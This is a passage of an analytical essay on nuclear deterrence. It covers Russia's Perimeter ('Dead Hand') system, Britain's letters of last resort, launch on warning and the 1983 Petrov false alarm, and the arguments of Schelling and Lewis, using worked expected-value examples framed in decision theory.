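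In the original plan, the leader could activate the system at the first signs of an attack. If no order to stop arrived within a set time, the command rockets would launch automatically. A leader who suspected a false alarm could therefore wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the alarm was real and he died. Hoffman told ABC News, in *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, that the purpose was to relieve pressure on ageing leaders, not to deter the United States. A guarantee of retaliation can make a mistaken launch less likely, because leaders don't have to rush the decision to launch.

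But the guarantee carried a risk, because an order to stop might not get through. According to the 2001 chapter, the planners rejected automatic launching for this reason, and by all indications the Soviet Union never deployed it. A person at a central or reserve command post has to order the launch. That person can do so without the leader only if the leader authorised such a launch beforehand, the post has lost contact with him, and detectors have registered nuclear explosions on national territory.

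Not everyone agrees that a person is needed to launch the missiles. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) summarises a 1992 interview with Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces. He described a system that would launch all the remaining missiles in response to a combination of light, radioactivity and blast pressure, without anyone pushing a button. When the interviewer asked whether an earthquake could set it off, Korobushin said it was not on and would be activated only in a crisis.

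Korobushin had been responsible for the missile forces' control systems, so his account can't easily be dismissed. But it conflicts with Soviet documents that Podvig (2025) cites in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. They show that officials in the 1980s discussed using an automatic mode in a "threatening period" and notifying the adversary that it was active. The idea did not win enough support among the leadership, and the system never operated in that mode. Korobushin may have been describing what the equipment could do. How much freedom the officers at the reserve post would have had matters more than whether there was a button, but Podvig does not know the answer.

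Hoffman calls these officers a "human firewall". He mentions some people who expect them to follow orders like cogs in a machine, and others who expect them to deliberate first. Suppose they would refuse to launch after half of all real attacks but would catch 95 per cent of false alarms. An attack would be worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100, or −45, to the attacker, so the attacker would still be deterred. The defender would make only a twentieth as many mistaken launches. This is a strong argument against removing the officers, at least when attackers stand to gain as little as in this example.

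In September 2026, Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* described a huge expansion of Object 1335, a bunker in the Urals from which a launch order would go out to surviving missiles. Between 2018 and 2024, the Russian military bought enough steel for the bunker to build three Eiffel Towers, and more than 600 kilometres of electric cable. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) adds that V. G. Khalin, a retired Russian general, said in 2026 that the bunker had the "technical capability to carry out an automatic retaliatory strike". Podvig told The Insider that the bunker was real but that Russia had never deactivated Dead Hand. He has long maintained that the system has no automatic response.

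Purchases of steel and cable don't show whether a person or a machine gives the launch order. Khalin's phrase could describe a mode that exists but that nobody uses, which would make his account consistent with Podvig's. The rules may also have changed since the Soviet documents were written. RAND takes the more alarming view of the system and lists a false attack warning from the Dead Hand among three main paths to an inadvertent nuclear war.

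### Who knows about it

A commitment deters only an attacker that knows of it, and the Soviet Union did little to make Perimeter known. The Russian outlet RBC, in *Что такое система «Мертвая рука» («Периметр») и как она работает*, says that the system entered combat duty in January 1985 and that the *New York Times* published the first press report on it in 1993. The newspaper reported that American intelligence had learned of the system in November 1984, by observing two test launches 40 minutes apart. The United States may therefore have known that Perimeter existed, but a missile test doesn't reveal what would happen if Moscow's leaders were dead. Podvig writes that the Soviet Union never tried to explain its launch procedures to the United States, which might not have believed the explanation anyway.

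Russian officials have since been more open. The commander of the missile forces said in a 2011 newspaper interview that Perimeter was on combat duty (Adevărul, *PERIMETR, „Mâna Moartă” a Rusiei*). In late July 2025, during a public quarrel with Donald Trump, former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev told him to remember how dangerous the "fabled 'Dead Hand'" could be (DW). Trump announced that he was moving two submarines, but did not specify whether they were nuclear-armed or only nuclear-powered (The Moscow Times, *Trump deploys nuclear submarines in row with Russia*, 2025). The Kremlin played the matter down a few days later (Shelton, *Russia warns against 'nuclear rhetoric' amid Trump row*, 2025).

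Medvedev's remark gave the United States no new evidence about how Perimeter works, and by every account the system is meant to respond to a nuclear attack, which was not what the two men were quarrelling about. Its reputation may still be useful to Russia. If an attacker thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the system would launch by itself, and expects no retaliation otherwise, attacking is worth 10 − 110 × 0.2, or −12. The rumour of an automatic system would then deter the attack, without the risk that a real one would launch by mistake.

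### Britain's sealed letters

Each new British prime minister writes to the commanders of the country's four ballistic-missile submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. These "letters of last resort" stay sealed in a safe on board, and the navy destroys them unread when the prime minister leaves office. Britain is open about the letters' existence but keeps secret whether they order retaliation.

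A prime minister who followed CDT would have no reason to order it, because an attacker will never read the letter and so can't be deterred by what it says. An attacker that was certain prime ministers reasoned like this would have nothing to fear from the submarines. (An FDT prime minister might order retaliation, if attackers were good at predicting what prime ministers write.)

The letters therefore deter because an attacker can't be sure whether the prime minister would order retaliation. If an attacker thinks that one prime minister in five would do so, and that the commander would obey, it again expects −12 from attacking. The prime minister can write "do not retaliate" and still benefit from the doubt. The arrangement is also fairly safe from false alarms, because a submarine hidden at sea can wait for days and its commander need not act on a report of missiles in flight. A more worrying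 error is that the commander could wrongly conclude that the government has been destroyed.

### Launch on warning and the alarm of 1983

Launch on warning means firing when sensors report incoming missiles, before any have landed. This saves the defender's missiles from destruction in their silos, but the leader has to decide before any explosion has confirmed the attack. It doesn't make a threat more credible in the sense used so far, because someone still has to decide to launch, and a defender who sees no point in retaliating after the explosions will see none a few minutes earlier.

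Korobushin said the Soviet missile forces aimed to be able to launch as soon as they detected an attack. By his account, satellites would detect the missiles about 30 minutes before impact, radar would confirm their course about 14 minutes before, and an order from Moscow would reach every launch site in 13 seconds. The leaders would therefore have more than 10 minutes to decide.

Podvig, by contrast, reports that after a study in the late 1960s, the Soviet Union chose to absorb an attack and then retaliate. In the early 1980s it began preparing to launch during an attack, but its procedure still relied on detecting the first nuclear explosions. It could wait for them because it expected enough of its weapons to survive. In one document, the military assumed that only about 15 per cent of its mobile launchers would survive, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.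 Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed a nuclear response to reliable data on a missile launch, and a 2024 amendment extended this to massive launches of aircraft and other weapons. Podvig thinks the wording may be partly intended to keep potential attackers uncertain.

On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system that had entered service nine months earlier reported a missile launch from the United States, and a few minutes later several more. The crew checked the equipment and found nothing wrong. But the operators could not see any missiles in the satellite's images, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported that the alarm was false. He thought that a surprise attack was unlikely and that the United States would not begin one with only a handful of missiles. He also knew that the system was new and that false alarms happened. Investigators reportedly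 found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

People often credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. Podvig considers the danger somewhat exaggerated, because Petrov's superiors would probably have recognised the alarm as false anyway. At most, they would probably have issued a "preliminary command", which connects the launch system without launching anything. They would then have waited for explosions, and none would have occurred.

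In Petrov's place, a machine connected only to the satellites would have launched, but one that waited for light, radioactivity and blast pressure would not have. Suppose a warning system gives a false alarm in one year out of ten, and the yearly chance of attack on an unbound defender is 1 per cent. The defender can then tolerate a 0.85 per cent yearly chance of mistaken retaliation, so it needs a second check that catches at least 92 per cent of the false alarms. Explosion sensors should easily catch that many, provided the machine and enough of the weapons can survive the explosions.

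The Soviet Union had other false alarms. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran his computer in training mode to impress a visiting official, without telling his superiors. Command centres up to the General Staff received a report that missiles had been launched from China, and an army command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about thirty command centres of the missile forces an order to go on combat alert, and only one division's centre obeyed.

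Nobody has launched a nuclear missile by mistake in about sixty years of keeping missiles on alert, but this record can't show that the yearly risk is below the 0.85 per cent that the defender can tolerate when the yearly chance of attack is 1 per cent. Even if the yearly chance of a mistaken launch were 1 per cent, there would be a 55 per cent chance of getting through sixty years without one. People made the decisions in those years, so the record is even weaker evidence about a machine that would make them alone.

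| Arrangement | What is settled in advance | What a person still decides | What an attacker can know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter as first planned | Launch unless someone stops it | Whether to switch it on, and whether to stop it | That it is on, if the planned notice is sent and believed |
| Perimeter as Podvig describes it | Who may order a launch if the leader is dead, and how the order travels | Whether to launch | That it exists, but not the exact rules |
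| Letters of last resort | The prime minister's instruction | Whether the government is gone, and whether to obey | That the letters exist, but not what they order |
| Launch on warning | That missiles are ready within minutes | Whether the warning is real, and whether to launch | What published doctrine allows |

### Leaving something to chance

In Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance", the defender raises the danger of a war that neither side would choose. This requires no machine and no promise to do something useless. Schelling illustrates it with two climbers chained together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to push the other off, since both would fall. But one can step closer to the edge or dance about on the loose gravel, and the climber less willing to run the risk will give in.

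Suppose an attacker would gain 10 from an attack and expects no retaliation for it, but needs several days of visible preparation. The defender responds by putting its forces on high alert. Each day that the two armed forces face each other brings a 2 per cent chance of an accidental war, which would leave the attacker with −100. Over four days the risk adds up to about 8 per cent, and going ahead is still worth about 1.5 to the attacker. Over five days the risk is nearly 10 per cent and going ahead is worth −0.6, so an attacker that needs five days would do better not to start. The defender faces the same danger but has more reason to accept it, because it would lose 100 in the attack, while the attacker would gain only 10. The method does not work against a surprise attack, because the risk has no time to build up.

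In a roundtable by Hymans, Pauly and colleagues (2023), *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, Pauly and McDermott object that accidents don't start wars unless someone chooses to fight. Leaders still have to decide how to respond after an accident or a false warning, just as the officers in the 1970s decided to ignore the mistaken alert order. If both sides' leaders were known to be CDT agents who saw no point in escalating, an accident would not lead to war, and the 2 per cent would shrink towards zero. Pauly and McDermott think the real risk comes from emotional leaders, so Schelling's threat is still a threat to retaliate, believable because somebody might not act sensibly.

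Other contributors to the roundtable question whether such threats are worth making. Joshua Rovner suggests that they may neither give a state leverage nor cause escalation. Janice Gross Stein points out that when Russia hinted at using nuclear weapons in Ukraine, the United States warned of a severe conventional response. A conventional threat is less severe than a nuclear one but easier to believe. In the example, a response that left the attacker with −20 instead of −100 would deter if its probability were above one third. A defender that could respond without losing another 5 might well do so.

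### Retaliating only where it might do good

The CDT defender has so far held back because it knew that retaliation would achieve nothing. In *Devil's bargains and the real world*, Lewis argues that nobody in a real nuclear war could know this. After a large attack, an American president would know that there had been many explosions and roughly where some of them were, but much less about what was left of the country. He could not assume that the enemy had already done all the damage it could. A counterattack might destroy missiles that the enemy had not yet fired, or persuade it to stop. It might also provoke a further attack, and it would kill vast numbers of people who had no say in the war.

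Suppose the attack has so far lowered the defender's payoff by 60, and another salvo would lower it by 40. If retaliating would lower it by 5, it is worth doing as long as it reduces the chance of a second salvo by more than 12.5 percentage points overall. A CDT agent could easily believe that it does, and an attacker would have to expect that the agent might. The defender would not need to rewire itself or intend anything irrational.

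Lewis thinks an intention to retaliate only where it might do good is enough to deter. Even a strike aimed solely at the enemy's unfired missiles would destroy a great deal around them, and the enemy would also dread losing the missiles. If such a strike left the attacker in the example with −30, a 25 per cent chance of it would be enough to deter. The attacker also can't be sure that an angry defender would be so restrained. Lewis therefore thinks an intention to do more is needlessly dangerous, and says that officers who have it should lose their posts at once.

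Gregory Kavka and Anthony Kenny replied that a worse threat must lie in the background. If the enemy fired everything it had at the cities, they argued, the United States would presumably answer in kind out of pure vengeance, and fear of this might be the only thing that keeps a smaller nuclear war from growing. Their point is stronger than it first appears, because a defender that retaliates only while something is left to save gives its attacker a reason to leave nothing and to make sure the defender knows it.

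Lewis accepts that an all-out salvo at the enemy's people could never be right. But he denies that the president could tell that an enemy attack was all-out. Lewis thinks the president would believe that some of the country might survive, and would still launch a counterattack that he hoped would serve a purpose. The prospect of that is frightening enough to deter the enemy. The United States did have plans for "massive attack options", but Lewis thinks that having plans doesn't show an intention to follow them. The plans still help to deter, because they "do not come bearing the label" that nobody will carry them out.

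Lewis's answer works best against a huge attack that leaves the defender in confusion, and less well against an attacker that destroys one city, shows that it has many missiles in reserve, and offers to stop. The defender then knows fairly well what has happened, and can see that retaliating would probably make things worse. The dispute also depends on how easy attackers are to deter. Lewis thinks it is easy, and he is right in the example, where any chance of full retaliation above 1 in 11 is enough. Deterring an attacker that enjoyed doing harm, or had far more to gain, would take a higher chance of retaliation.

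A firmer threat is worth only a small additional risk of error. Suppose Lewis's policy stops 80 per cent of attacks and leaves the defender with −100 on average when it fails, while certain, all-out retaliation stops 90 per cent and leaves the defender with −105 when it fails. If the chance of attack on an unbound defender is 10 per cent, the firmer threat is better only if it adds less than about 0.9 percentage points to the chance of a mistaken war. If the chance of attack is 1 per cent, the limit is about 0.09 percentage points.
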